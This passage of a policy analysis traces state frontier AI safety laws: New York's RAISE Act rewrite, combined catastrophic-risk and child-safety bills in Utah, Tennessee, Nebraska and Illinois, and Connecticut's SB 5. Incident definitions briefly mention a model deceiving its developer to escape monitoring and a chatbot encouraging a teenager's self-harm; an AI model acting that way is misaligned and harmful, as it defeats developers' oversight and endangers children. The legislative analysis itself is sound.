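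Some opponents wanted a veto. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) wrote for the trade association NetChoice that the bill would add to a patchwork of state laws and punish developers for other people's misuse under vague standards such as "unreasonable risk." The AI Alliance warned that the bill would effectively block the release of open-source frontier models, because developers cannot control what others do with them. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. Transformer found that the network also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against this and other New York bills.

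Tech:NYC, the local industry association, asked for the RAISE Act to use California's text. Its president, Julie Samuels, told City & State that matching California would create "a national standard" (*Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, 2025). Leading the Future, a super PAC with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. The super PAC's spokesperson told Finger Lakes Public Radio (2025) that it wanted a consistent national framework.

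On December 9, Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced the entire bill with SB 53's wording, nearly verbatim. A source quoted by Lapowsky in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* described her message as "Take it or leave it." Legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy, and City & State's sources expected a veto if she insisted. But the legislators had a weak position, because the bill would have died if Hochul had not acted on it by the end of the year (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*).

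The two sides settled ten days later, with California's text as the base. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* described what legislators recovered. They restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and a reasonable belief that one has happened is enough to start the 72 hours. Safety frameworks must describe "in detail" how a company handles each risk, not just its approach. Legislators also got the new oversight office and the $3 million maximum for repeat violations, although Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million.

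Bores himself introduced the Assembly's version of the replacement in January 2026. The Senate passed S 8828 by 58 to 1 on January 28, and the Assembly passed it on March 11. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026) lists only one text of the bill, so it seems nobody amended it after its introduction.

### What the replacement weakened

The most important loss was the ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A large developer must still follow its published framework, so Halden would break the law if it released a model it had committed in its framework to hold back. But Halden writes the framework and can revise it, as under SB 53.

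The maximum penalties fell by 90 percent, and the reporting duty narrowed. The June text would have required a report of stolen model weights if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The final law, like SB 53, does not require a report in that case. Lapowsky wrote that California's wording required disclosure only after harm had occurred, which is correct except when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

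The replacement mostly narrowed which companies the law covers. Halden's rival, with an equally large model and revenue of $50 million, would have had every duty in the June text because of its spending on computing power. Under the replacement, it has only the light duties that SB 53 gives such companies. The law also became slightly broader in one respect, because a frontier model no longer has to cost more than $100 million to train and fine-tuning now counts toward the 10^26 operations. The light duties therefore apply to some cheaper models that the June text would not have covered.

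The replacement also dropped the provision on knowledge distillation. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that this "let China off the hook," because the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used distillation to train its models. The June text only partly supports that complaint. It counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million, but its duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on frontier models in total. A company whose only frontier model was a $6 million distilled one would have had no duties. The switch from a spending threshold to a revenue threshold probably matters more, because Chinese developers generally have lower revenue, as City & State noted.

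### What it added

The table shows the results of the three tests for the replacement's main additions, with the introduced bill as the baseline. "Mostly" reflects the change from a spending threshold to a revenue threshold.

| Addition | Same harm? | Same companies? | Same trigger? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight office | Yes | Binds the state | Not applicable | Supporting |
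| Ownership and contact filings | Indirectly | Mostly | Yes | Supporting |
| Fees to pay for oversight | Indirectly | Mostly | Yes | Supporting |
| Summaries of risk assessments | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Supporting |
| Basic product facts | Barely | Partly | Yes | Minor disclosure |
| Option to report under federal rules | No new harm | Partly | Partly | Limit on regulation |

New York added the filing requirement, for which Cooley found no parallel in California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which the developer must renew at least every two years. Halden would have to name every investor with a stake of 5 percent or more if it were privately held, but only an owner of 50 percent or more if it were publicly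 traded. The new office can charge $1,000 for each day a filing is late, so a company a month late could owe about $30,000, plus any unpaid fees.

A strict reader could classify the list of investors as corporate disclosure, because it would not stop anyone from building a biological weapon. One could also call it a supporting provision, because the office needs to know who controls a dangerous model and whom to contact about it. The filing's narrow scope supports this second reading, since it applies only to frontier developers and serves no other regulatory program in the act.

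The office is closer to what Dean Ball warned about than anything in SB 53's final text. It is assigned only to the RAISE Act, and it can require additional reports only for purposes consistent with the act. But the office did not come from a sponsor of a stalled bill on another harm. Gounardes cited it as one of the legislature's gains in a negotiation over how strict the safety law would be.

New York's law requires the same product facts as California's. The June text had no such list, so by the strict harm test, the law's one arguable accretion was copied from California.

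### Allies who read their own cause into the bill

A keyword search of the three texts would produce a few false matches. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act has no education provision. The March text voided terms in standard-form contracts only if they shifted a developer's liability for safety violations onto others, so it was not a general consumer protection. The June text mentions "customer privacy" as a reason to redact a published safety protocol.

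Child-safety advocates took an interest in the bill. Tech Oversight (2025) published a letter to Hochul from New York parents, some of whom had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media. The parents wrote that the bill would stop a company from releasing a model that encouraged self-harm in minors until it fixed the model. The bill did not go that far, because harm to individual children fell well short of its definition of critical harm.

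The parents asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed and did not ask her to add a rule for children. A safety bill can gain allies from another cause without gaining their provisions, in this case because the allies believed the bill already did what they wanted. They also praised the bill for not creating "a new bureaucracy," but the compromise a week later created an office.

### Copying as a reason for narrowness

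Much of the final act uses California's wording. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) report in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* that most of the legislative findings match California's and that New York borrowed key definitions, including that of catastrophic risk. In adopting this text, New York also adopted the limits California had already negotiated on which harms count.

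Copying California's text also makes additions harder to justify. Companies value identical laws because they can comply with both in the same way, and every local addition reduces that benefit. Hochul presented the law as a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states. Adding a rule on hiring or training data would have broken the alignment that made the deal attractive. Legislators also had little time to propose additions, because the governor and legislative leaders settled the terms in ten days, and the resulting bill passed in its original form.

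New York left out CalCompute. It already had a public-private research consortium, Empire AI, which the act exempts from its requirements. It also left out SB 53's whistleblower protections, probably because existing state law may already cover the same employees, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer. A state that copies a bill can therefore drop a subject bundled into it, although New York kept the product facts.

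But copying SB 53 cannot explain why RAISE was originally narrow, because both chambers had passed RAISE almost four weeks before Senator Wiener added the main safety duties to SB 53. The sponsors may have borrowed from SB 1047, but would still have had to choose which parts to take. The March and June texts are therefore better evidence of how New York legislators behave than the final law, which largely reflects decisions made in California.

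### Industry pressure or restraint

Critics saw the rewrite as a victory for lobbyists. Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, pointed out that the investor Ron Conway and Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for Hochul, and that her draft moved toward the industry's demands. Bores also blamed pressure from large technology companies, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure after NY Gov Hochul severely scales back AI safety legislation*.

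Hochul's campaign received money from both sides, including $250,000 from a fundraiser Bores held. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on government decisions. Lapowsky's sources also said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of RAISE's wording to SB 53's, so the governor's draft went further than the local lobby had asked. In her approval message, Hochul gave a different reason for the changes, objecting that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). That objection could justify clearer standards, but it does not explain a 90 percent cut in penalties.

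Industry pressure is the most plausible explanation for much of the weakening. It is a poor explanation for the absence of bias and copyright rules, because the bill never contained any for lobbyists to remove. None of the five objections in Hedger's letter is that the bill covered unrelated subjects. The sponsors chose a narrow subject, and the later fight was over how strict the requirements within it would be.

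The sponsors' restraint may have been a response to pressure. They knew what had happened to SB 1047, and Bores was showing drafts to AI companies months before the bill had a number. If he left out a discrimination rule because he expected it to create more opponents, the industry's influence would not appear in any version of the text. However, Bores told Transformer that he wrote the bill because companies had not kept the voluntary safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

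According to Andrews, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result and said that having similar laws in two large states was good for policy overall. Companies that have prepared to comply with one text have a reason to resist additions on any subject when another state adopts it.

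## Bills that joined catastrophic risk to child protection

The best evidence that frontier safety bills also address other issues comes from bills introduced in the 2026 sessions of the Utah, Tennessee, Nebraska and Illinois legislatures. These bills would have required AI companies to plan for both disasters of the kind SB 53 covers and chatbot harm to individual children. None of the combined bills became law. Committees in Tennessee and Nebraska cut the catastrophic-risk provisions and kept the chatbot rules. Illinois enacted SB 315, which covers catastrophic risk but does not require a child-protection plan.

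### The combined design in Utah

Utah's HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), is the simplest of the four. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced it on January 19. It uses SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. It also adds a *child safety risk*, which is a foreseeable risk that a chatbot will behave toward a minor in a way that, if a person did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. The bill calls either risk a "covered risk."

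A *covered chatbot* is a service that holds humanlike conversations, is likely to attract minors and has at least a million monthly users. A large frontier developer that runs one must publish and follow a child protection plan as well as a public safety plan. Each plan explains how the company applies recognized standards, assesses and reduces the risk, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. Only the public safety plan must cover danger thresholds, the security of model weights and the company's internal use of its models.

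The bill also defines two types of incident. A *critical safety incident* can be a catastrophe, a theft of model weights, a dangerous loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A *child safety incident* can involve a single child. The company has 15 days to report either type to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If a critical safety incident puts lives in imminent danger, the company must also tell the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours, but the bill sets no such deadline when a chatbot is endangering a child.

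Suppose Halden, the invented frontier developer, runs a chatbot with five million users, and the chatbot encourages a 15-year-old to self-harm. SB 53 would not require a report, because the case does not fit any of its incident types. Under HB 286, Halden would probably have to report it if the teenager was hurt. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same maximums as for the public safety plan.

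HB 286 therefore extended the California template to another harm without covering more companies, since every company with child-protection duties would already have had duties on catastrophic risk. The trigger for the child-protection duties was a little wider, because the chatbot could run on any general-purpose model, including one trained with far less than 10^26 operations.

### Where the bills reached new companies

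The other three states went further than Utah by covering chatbot companies that do not build frontier models. Senator Tanya Storer's *Legislative Bill 1083* (Nebraska Legislature, 2026) applied to any *large chatbot provider*, meaning a company that offers a covered chatbot in the state and, with its affiliates, has revenue of at least $25 million a year. That is a twentieth of the revenue threshold for frontier developers, and there is no minimum for computing power.

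Pebble, an invented company, sells a homework helper with two million monthly users. It has revenue of $30 million and rents its model from Halden. Utah's bill would not have applied to Pebble, but Nebraska's would have required it to publish a plan, assess the risks to children before switching to a new model, and report child safety incidents to the attorney general.

| | Utah HB 286 | Tennessee HB 1898 | Nebraska LB 1083 |
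|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | Two | Two | One, covering both risks |
| Companies with child-protection duties | Large frontier developers with a covered chatbot | Chatbot companies with revenue of $25 million or more | Chatbot companies with revenue of $25 million or more |
| Maximum penalty for large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty for other chatbot companies | None | $50,000 | $50,000 |

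Tennessee's drafters may have widened a Utah-style text without adjusting all of it. Legilist's *HB 1898* (2026) summarizes the bill as it stood before the Senate narrowed it. That version still defined a child safety risk by reference to a chatbot that a frontier developer operates. Under a literal reading, Pebble would have had to write a child safety plan, but the plan would have had no risks to cover.

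Illinois had two combined bills. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the Senate bill on February 3, and Representative Daniel Didech's HB 4705 was its House counterpart. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) describes a single "public safety and child protection plan" for frontier developers and large chatbot providers. According to Cutinello, who covered a Senate hearing on the bill, its revenue thresholds were also $25 million and $500 million. Both bills required outside audits of large frontier developers.

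The child-protection duties fail the harm test in all four states and pass the company test only in Utah.

Critics of safety legislation could also cite two other provisions of Nebraska's bill. One created a fund for juvenile mental health services, which was unrelated to frontier models, and the bill specified no source of money for it. The other let the attorney general redefine "frontier model," "large frontier developer" and "large chatbot provider" by regulation, to keep up with the technology. California's legislators had removed a similar power from SB 53 four months earlier. Nebraska's provision gave the attorney general discretion over both frontier developers and chatbot providers, but no power to add a third kind of harm.

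### Why the sponsors joined the subjects

The first version of the bill in each state already covered both catastrophic risk and child protection, so the two were bundled from the start rather than child protection being added to a narrow safety bill on its way to passing. The sponsors also planned this openly. Fiefia drafted HB 286 with AI experts and child safety groups, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. In the Nebraska Legislature's *Introducer's Statement of Intent*, Storer presents the bill as covering both the most widely used chatbots and the most advanced AI systems.

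This distinction arguably matters more to people who study bills than to a company that has to obey them. SB 53 was a law about catastrophic risk, and within four months legislators in four other states had combined its main provisions with rules for another harm. These bills support the claim that the template for safety legislation will not stay narrow when other states copy it. They are not evidence that it will expand to cover bias or copyright, since neither the Utah nor the Nebraska text regulates those subjects.

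Fiefia argued that catastrophic risk and child protection belonged together because the same failure leads to both harms. In the House debate, he said a teenager named Adam had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* reports that Fiefia blamed a company for releasing its product early to beat a competitor and ignoring its own safety protocols. Requiring companies to publish and follow a safety plan would address that kind of conduct whether it endangered one child or thousands of people.

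Storer also had a legal reason. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety. The Nebraska Legislature's account of the February 9 hearing, *AI safety regulations considered*, reports her argument that LB 1083 complied with the order because the order lets states regulate AI as it relates to minors. Andrew Doris, a policy analyst at the nonprofit Secure AI Project, later made a similar case for the Tennessee bill.

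The trade association NetChoice disputed this reading. It argued that the White House had left room only for general laws that protect children, such as those against fraud or sexual exploitation, whereas Tennessee's bill created duties specifically for AI companies. NetChoice did not raise a further problem with Storer's argument, which is that an exception for child safety would not obviously protect the half of her bill on bioweapons and cyberattacks.

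Anthropic supported HB 4705, the combined bill in the Illinois House, according to *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026), which does not report the company's reasons. Anthropic is a large frontier developer with a popular chatbot, so both the catastrophic-risk and the child-protection duties would have applied to it. Its support shows that at least one company that would have faced both sets of duties did not insist on a narrow bill.

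Under the rider theory, a weak proposal has to be attached to a stronger bill to pass. If either half of these bills needed the other to pass, it was probably the half on catastrophic risk. Child protection already had its own bills. Fiefia was sponsoring a second one on how minors use chatbots and told Deseret News (2026) that both "come from the same place," and the Nebraska committee that heard LB 1083 considered a separate chatbot bill the same day. The sponsors also relied heavily on stories about teenagers when they argued for the combined bills. A sponsor worried about bioweapons therefore had good reason to want a child-protection section.

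### Utah: a bill the White House called unfixable

HB 286 changed little before it stalled. Fiefia's first substitute, dated January 28 in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), kept both plans and added an account to pay for enforcement. Penalties the attorney general won under the act would go into the account, and the legislature could release the money for further enforcement of the act. This partly supports Dean Ball's warning about regulators in search of work, since an office that keeps its penalties has a reason to look for violations. But the office could not have spent the money on policing other harms, so the account is a supporting provision.

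On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore Jr., that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable." Axios' *Scoop*, which obtained the letter, found no legal argument in it. A source told Axios that White House officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over two weeks and urged him to drop the bill, without offering any changes that would make it acceptable. The executive order had named only Colorado, so many people had expected the administration to target Democratic states first.

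The bill reached the House floor, where Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" it, Utah's term for setting a bill aside. The House never voted on it. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would continue to study the proposal, according to UPR. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracker, lists the bill as dead on March 6.

The child-protection plan evidently did not prevent federal opposition to HB 286, though it is less clear that the plan hurt the bill. The letter objected to the bill as a whole, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already criticized California's law, which has no such plan.

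### Tennessee: an amendment after a phone call

In Tennessee, one House subcommittee and two full committees approved the combined bill, HB 1898, in March by votes of 7 to 0, 20 to 0 and 11 to 0 (LegiScan, *TN HB1898*, 2026). The opposition came from trade associations, including NetChoice, for which Bos wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 23 (*Tennessee SB 2171/HB 1898*, 2026).

The change came in the Senate, where Senator Ken Yager, the sponsor of the Senate version, SB 2171, told a committee on April 7 that the White House had suggested an amendment after a phone call that morning. He said the bill no longer regulated a company just for being a frontier developer and now covered "only chatbots," in remarks that another Axios *Scoop* quoted. Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026), a machine-written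 summary of the hearing, gives a similar account. Large chatbot companies would still have to publish child-safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $50,000. The committee approved the amended bill by 6 votes to 3.

A week later, StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) also reported that the amendments had narrowed the bill, but it described plans for catastrophic risk as still part of it. Yager's account is more convincing. StateScoop credited the amendments with introducing the revenue and user thresholds, but these were already in the earlier text that Legilist summarizes, so StateScoop seems to have mixed up the versions.

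The House probably passed the narrower text too. It adopted a third amendment on April 16 and then approved the bill 94 to 0. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists a fiscal memo for the third amendment with the drafting number 17065, and BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) gives the same number for one of the Senate's amendments.

This would also explain why CCIA's *HB 1898* (2026), a trade association's letter of April 10, still criticized the bill's "catastrophic risk" language, as the House had not yet adopted the change. CCIA complained that the language came from early proposals that California and New York had since revised. It also objected to the child-protection half, arguing that safety features for children belong in finished products and that the bill would force design changes on general-purpose models. That objection is hard to reconcile with the bill, which made chatbot companies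 responsible for the child-safety plan and let them choose their own measures.

The bill failed even after it was narrowed. The Senate sent SB 2171 back to its Commerce and Labor Committee on April 15, the day before the House vote, and never passed it. The *Research Plan* (2026) of TACIR, a state advisory commission, confirms that the bill failed. It lists the bill among the session's chatbot bills and mentions its child-safety assessments but not catastrophic risk.

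Tennessee's bill kept its child-protection provisions and lost its catastrophic-risk provisions, so the added subject displaced the original one. Child protection was an addition only by comparison with the California law on which the drafters had built, since it was in Tennessee's bill from the beginning.

### Nebraska: another senator's bill under the same number

At the Nebraska hearing on Storer's bill, seven people besides Storer testified for it, including representatives of the attorney general's office, the Secure AI Project, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference. Nobody testified against it. Storer then made it her priority bill, a designation that improves a bill's chance of reaching debate.

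The committee voted 7 to 0 to replace the bill anyway. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) explains that amendment AM 2618 deleted the entire text and inserted LB 939, a chatbot bill by Senator Dave Murman.

Murman's text kept only the child-protection half of Storer's bill and made it much stricter. It would have required chatbot platforms to put their users' psychological well-being and privacy ahead of profit, and barred minors from using chatbots with humanlike features. Users and parents could have sued for $100 to $10,000 per user and incident, or for their actual losses if these were greater. A platform found to have wronged 100,000 users once each would have owed at least $10 million. Under Storer's bill, Pebble would have faced at most $50,000 per violation and no such lawsuits from users.

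This episode fits the rider theory best of any in these states. A senator's proposal had stalled, a committee put it into a bill with priority status, and the wording came from an identifiable bill of the same session. However, the theory predicts that the host bill will grow, and here the added proposal replaced the bill's original contents.

The swap was easier because two members of the coalition behind LB 1083, the Family Alliance and the Catholic Conference, had also testified for Murman's bill and so still had a proposal they supported. The Secure AI Project was not on Murman's list of supporters. A sponsor who adds a second subject to attract allies risks those allies settling for a bill that covers only their subject.

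Axios reported that White House officials had pressed for changes in Nebraska too, and that some people familiar with the talks saw this as pressure to weaken or abandon the bill. The committee statement does not give a reason for the replacement. Federal pressure could explain why the committee dropped the frontier duties, but not why it chose a text that allows private lawsuits.

The displacement was also incomplete, because LB 1083 formally died with its original text. LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) shows that the committee sent the bill to the floor with AM 2618 on March 24 and that the legislature postponed it indefinitely on April 17 without a floor vote on the amendment. By then Nebraska had enacted chatbot rules in a different bill, LB 525, which the governor signed on April 14 according to Ungovr (2026). Those rules came from the chatbot bill that the committee had heard alongside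 Storer's.

### Illinois: the child-protection layer drops out

In Illinois, child protection was the subject that was dropped. The Senate held two long hearings in April 2026 on nearly four dozen AI bills, while legislators negotiated privately with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had both hired lobbyists in the state capital. In May, Edly-Allen stopped pursuing her combined bill and took over SB 315, which became part of a package of eight AI bills. She told Moore that she had switched because of "recommendations and red lines" that came up in the talks, but did not say whose red lines they were.

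Both companies supported SB 315. A vice president of OpenAI said that laws like those of California, New York and Illinois were creating "a de facto nationwide approach." A child-protection plan would have set Illinois apart from the other two, so companies that wanted matching laws had a reason to resist it. This can be only part of the explanation, because the final bill also required yearly audits, which neither other state requires, and Anthropic had been willing to accept the child-protection plan.

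The final law also omits a public computing cluster proposed earlier in the session. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* combined a frontier safety act with the same title as SB 315 and ILCompute, a cluster like California's CalCompute. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarizes the enrolled act in detail and lists no such cluster.

For SB 315, as for SB 53 with its placeholder, the first working text is the better baseline. The AI text arrived on May 11, 2026, when the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* replaced everything after the enacting clause. Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker, dates the introduction of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act to January 24, 2025. That date can mislead, because the bill that the Senate president filed that day was a shell, a nearly empty bill that legislators keep in reserve. The first of the Senate's three constitutional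 readings took place almost 16 months before the act's text existed.

The Senate adopted four amendments on May 21. The first inserted the act and the second rewrote it in full. The other two were deletions:

- The third *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* removed a sentence that would have stopped many cities and counties from regulating disclosures about the use of AI "in commercial communications with consumers."
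- The fourth *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) removed a rule on modified models. If another company had altered Halden's model, the rule would have made clear that Halden was not the developer of the altered version. Without it, the answer depends on the general definition of a developer.

The sentence on consumer disclosures is the only part of these amendments that resembles a consumer provision. It would have prevented local rules that might protect consumers, while offering no protection itself, and it was in the bill for less than a day.

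The same day, the Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5. The House passed it without amendment on May 27, by 110 to 0. Didech, whose own bill had the child-protection provisions, sponsored SB 315 in the House. Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6.

| Provision | Same harm? | Same companies? | Same trigger? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Supporting |
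| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Supporting |
| Ownership filings and fees | Indirectly | Yes | Yes | Supporting |
| Limit on local consumer-disclosure rules (removed) | No | No | No | Limit on regulation |
| Rule on modified models (removed) | No new harm | Affects coverage | Yes | Coverage |

The act requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor each year to examine how they manage catastrophic risk. It also regulates the auditor's access to the company and the publication of results. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates of the earlier state laws had failed to obtain such a requirement.

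Both combined bills already included the audits, and Moore described them as part of SB 315 on May 14, before the second amendment. The negotiators therefore removed one of the bill's two subjects and kept the most demanding duty on the other. By the definitions used here, Illinois narrowed its proposal without weakening the remaining part.

### Who narrowed the bills

| Bill | Subjects at the start | Subjects in the latest text | Outcome |
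|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Catastrophic risk, child safety | Both | Died without a floor vote |
| Tennessee HB 1898 | Catastrophic risk, child safety | Probably child safety only | Passed the House, failed in the Senate |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Catastrophic risk, child safety | Both; the committee proposed chatbots only | Postponed indefinitely |
| Illinois SB 3261 | Catastrophic risk, child safety | Both | Its sponsor moved to SB 315 |
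| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Became law |

The pressure to narrow these bills came mostly from outside the legislatures. Tennessee is the clearest case, because the sponsor said publicly that the White House had suggested the amendment, and House committees had approved the wider bill with no votes against it. In Illinois, the sponsor changed position after negotiations that included the two companies. Constitutional limits on combining subjects seem to have played no part. Tennessee's bill was titled "relative to artificial intelligence," which was broad enough to cover both catastrophic risk and child protection.

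The federal exception for child safety may explain why two Republican states ended up with chatbot bills. It gave sponsors a reason to add child protection in January, and in spring it made the catastrophic-risk provisions the obvious ones to drop. Yager's amendment also suggests that the White House was more tolerant of AI-specific rules for children than NetChoice had predicted. Utah does not fit this explanation well, because White House officials reportedly offered Fiefia no specific changes, and one told him that nothing he could do would satisfy them.

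Four cases are too few to establish who usually narrows such bills, and they are not independent. The definitions in the Utah and Nebraska bills match almost word for word, and the Secure AI Project supported the bills in both Nebraska and Tennessee, so the drafters may have worked from a common source. The same administration intervened in all three Republican states within a few months. Illinois differed from them in party control, in the companies' role in the talks and in the bill that passed, so it is impossible to tell which difference mattered. The decisive conversations were private, and public accounts of them come largely from sponsors and unnamed sources.

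Despite these failures, a bill that joins the two subjects can pass. Connecticut put rules on frontier developers, chatbots and youth safety into one bill in 2026, and it became law.

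## Omnibus laws that contain frontier safety provisions

Connecticut's SB 5 and the European Union's AI Act each regulate developers of the most capable models alongside chatbots, hiring software or copyright. In both places, lawmakers were already working on discrimination or product safety when they added provisions on these models, so neither law began as a frontier safety bill. Critics of safety bills predict the opposite order, with the safety provisions coming first. In Congress, the first published draft of the Great American AI Act already combined safety duties with provisions on education and labor data. Seven weeks later, its sponsors introduced the safety part as a separate bill.

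### One section out of 39

SB 5 passed the Connecticut Senate by 32 to 4 and the House by 131 to 17, according to CT Mirror (2026), and Governor Ned Lamont signed it. The enacted text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), has 39 sections and is 74 pages long. Only section 2, about five pages long, concerns catastrophic risk. Other sections cover subscriptions to AI services, companion chatbots, hiring software, hidden labels in AI-generated media, layoffs, computer science lessons, state agencies' own use of AI, and minors' use of social media. No section deals with copyright.

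Section 2 protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. Its thresholds for computing power, revenue and harm match California's, but unlike California's, its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover a model that escapes the control of its developer or user.

By January 1, 2027, a large developer such as the invented Halden must have a channel through which employees who work on these risks can report dangers anonymously. It must give them reasonable updates and, at least every quarter, share the reports with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Frontier developers of any size must tell these employees about their rights. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company of Halden's size. The attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction.

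The protection may also be weaker than it looks, because section 2, read literally, forbids rules, policies and contracts that allow retaliation, not individual acts of retaliation. If a Halden manager demoted an engineer for reporting a lawful but dangerous experiment, and no company policy allowed the demotion, the engineer might have trouble using section 2. The state's older whistleblower law might not help either, because it mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes section 2 more broadly, as a ban on retaliation itself.

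The Future of Privacy Forum points out that Connecticut does not require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report on new models or notify the state of incidents. Most of SB 5's duties fall on other companies, so it is not a frontier safety bill as defined here.

The committee's first full draft, also titled *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), would have required a large developer to investigate every report and, if it confirmed a catastrophic danger, "immediately take action to eliminate such danger." The legislature dropped this duty, the only one in the section that could have changed how a company handled a model. The draft would also have let the Commissioner of Consumer Protection write regulations to implement the section and impose its penalties. The enacted version leaves enforcement to the attorney general alone.

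The loss of the commissioner's role is relevant to Dean Ball's argument about regulators looking for work. The role would have given an agency that mostly dealt with consumer complaints some authority over frontier developers, though only to carry out the whistleblower rules. The agency did not seem eager to take it on. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), the department told the committee that the bill would give it new responsibilities and that the governor's budget had no money for them.

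### How Connecticut's bill came together

Connecticut's bill combined catastrophic risk with other subjects before anyone amended the text. In the first full draft, the whistleblower section came directly after a consumer rule on AI subscriptions. Testimony at the March hearing shows that the bill also covered chatbots and hiring decisions by then.

On April 21, Senator James Maroney, the bill's main author, replaced its entire text on the Senate floor. CT Mirror described the result as a patchwork of several bills, including parts of SB 86 and HB 5037, which Governor Lamont had backed, and a labor committee provision on hiring decisions.

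Fewer of these subjects were new to SB 5 than this account might suggest, according to the official comparison in the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026). The committee's bill already had sections on chatbots, hiring software and a *regulatory sandbox* (a program that lets companies test products under relaxed rules), which the April amendment revised. The main additions were limits on minors' use of social media, which came from HB 5037, and a review of government data that might be useful for AI, which resembles a section of SB 86. The amendment also removed several provisions, including one that would have stopped AI from overriding state employees' union contracts.

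The social media section is the clearest add-on in SB 5. It regulates platforms that use personalized algorithms to choose what minors see, including platforms that have nothing to do with frontier models. By default, it limits minors to an hour a day on these personalized feeds. The wording can be traced to another bill from the same session, as the rider theory predicts, although SB 5 had already been about "online safety" since February.

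Governor Lamont is the most likely reason for the change. He had threatened to veto Maroney's 2025 bill, and the House had refused to vote on it. In 2026, CT Mirror reported, the amendments showed that Lamont was willing to have his own bills pass or fail together with Maroney's, and the House then agreed to take up the combined bill. This is the best American example of a sponsor gaining support by accepting someone else's provisions. Senator Wiener also needed a governor's signature after a veto, but Governor Newsom's advisers recommended more provisions on frontier models, not rules on another subject.

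The bargain had drawbacks for some of SB 5's allies. Local 1298 of the Communications Workers of America had testified for Maroney's SB 5 but against the governor's SB 86, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) on SB 86. The union complained that SB 86 lacked many of SB 5's protections. The final act included parts of SB 86 and no longer had the section on state employees' contracts.

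Maroney gave a more ordinary explanation for the merger, saying that the session was nearly over, many AI bills were waiting for a vote, and senators were "trying to combine where we can." One Republican senator complained that the latest full replacement of the bill was the third or fourth in about 24 hours. Time pressure is not among the four premises of the critics' argument, but it can produce the same result. When there is time to debate only one bill instead of four, a legislator may accept a provision that would have passed on its own in a longer session.

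Nobody seems to have used section 2 to pass any of these provisions. The governor's provisions were added to a bill that already had dozens of sections, and they would have fit just as well without the whistleblower rules.

### Two earlier bills about discrimination

SB 5 was Maroney's third attempt at a broad AI law, and discrimination was central to the first two. Those bills, from 2024 and 2025, both passed the Senate but failed when Lamont threatened a veto, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*.

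| Text | Bias | Copyright | General-purpose or frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 2 (2024), committee draft | Impact assessments and a duty of care | Duty of care toward intellectual property | Broad safety and data duties |
| SB 2 (2025), committee version | Duty of care for high-risk systems | None | Documentation to help users check for bias |
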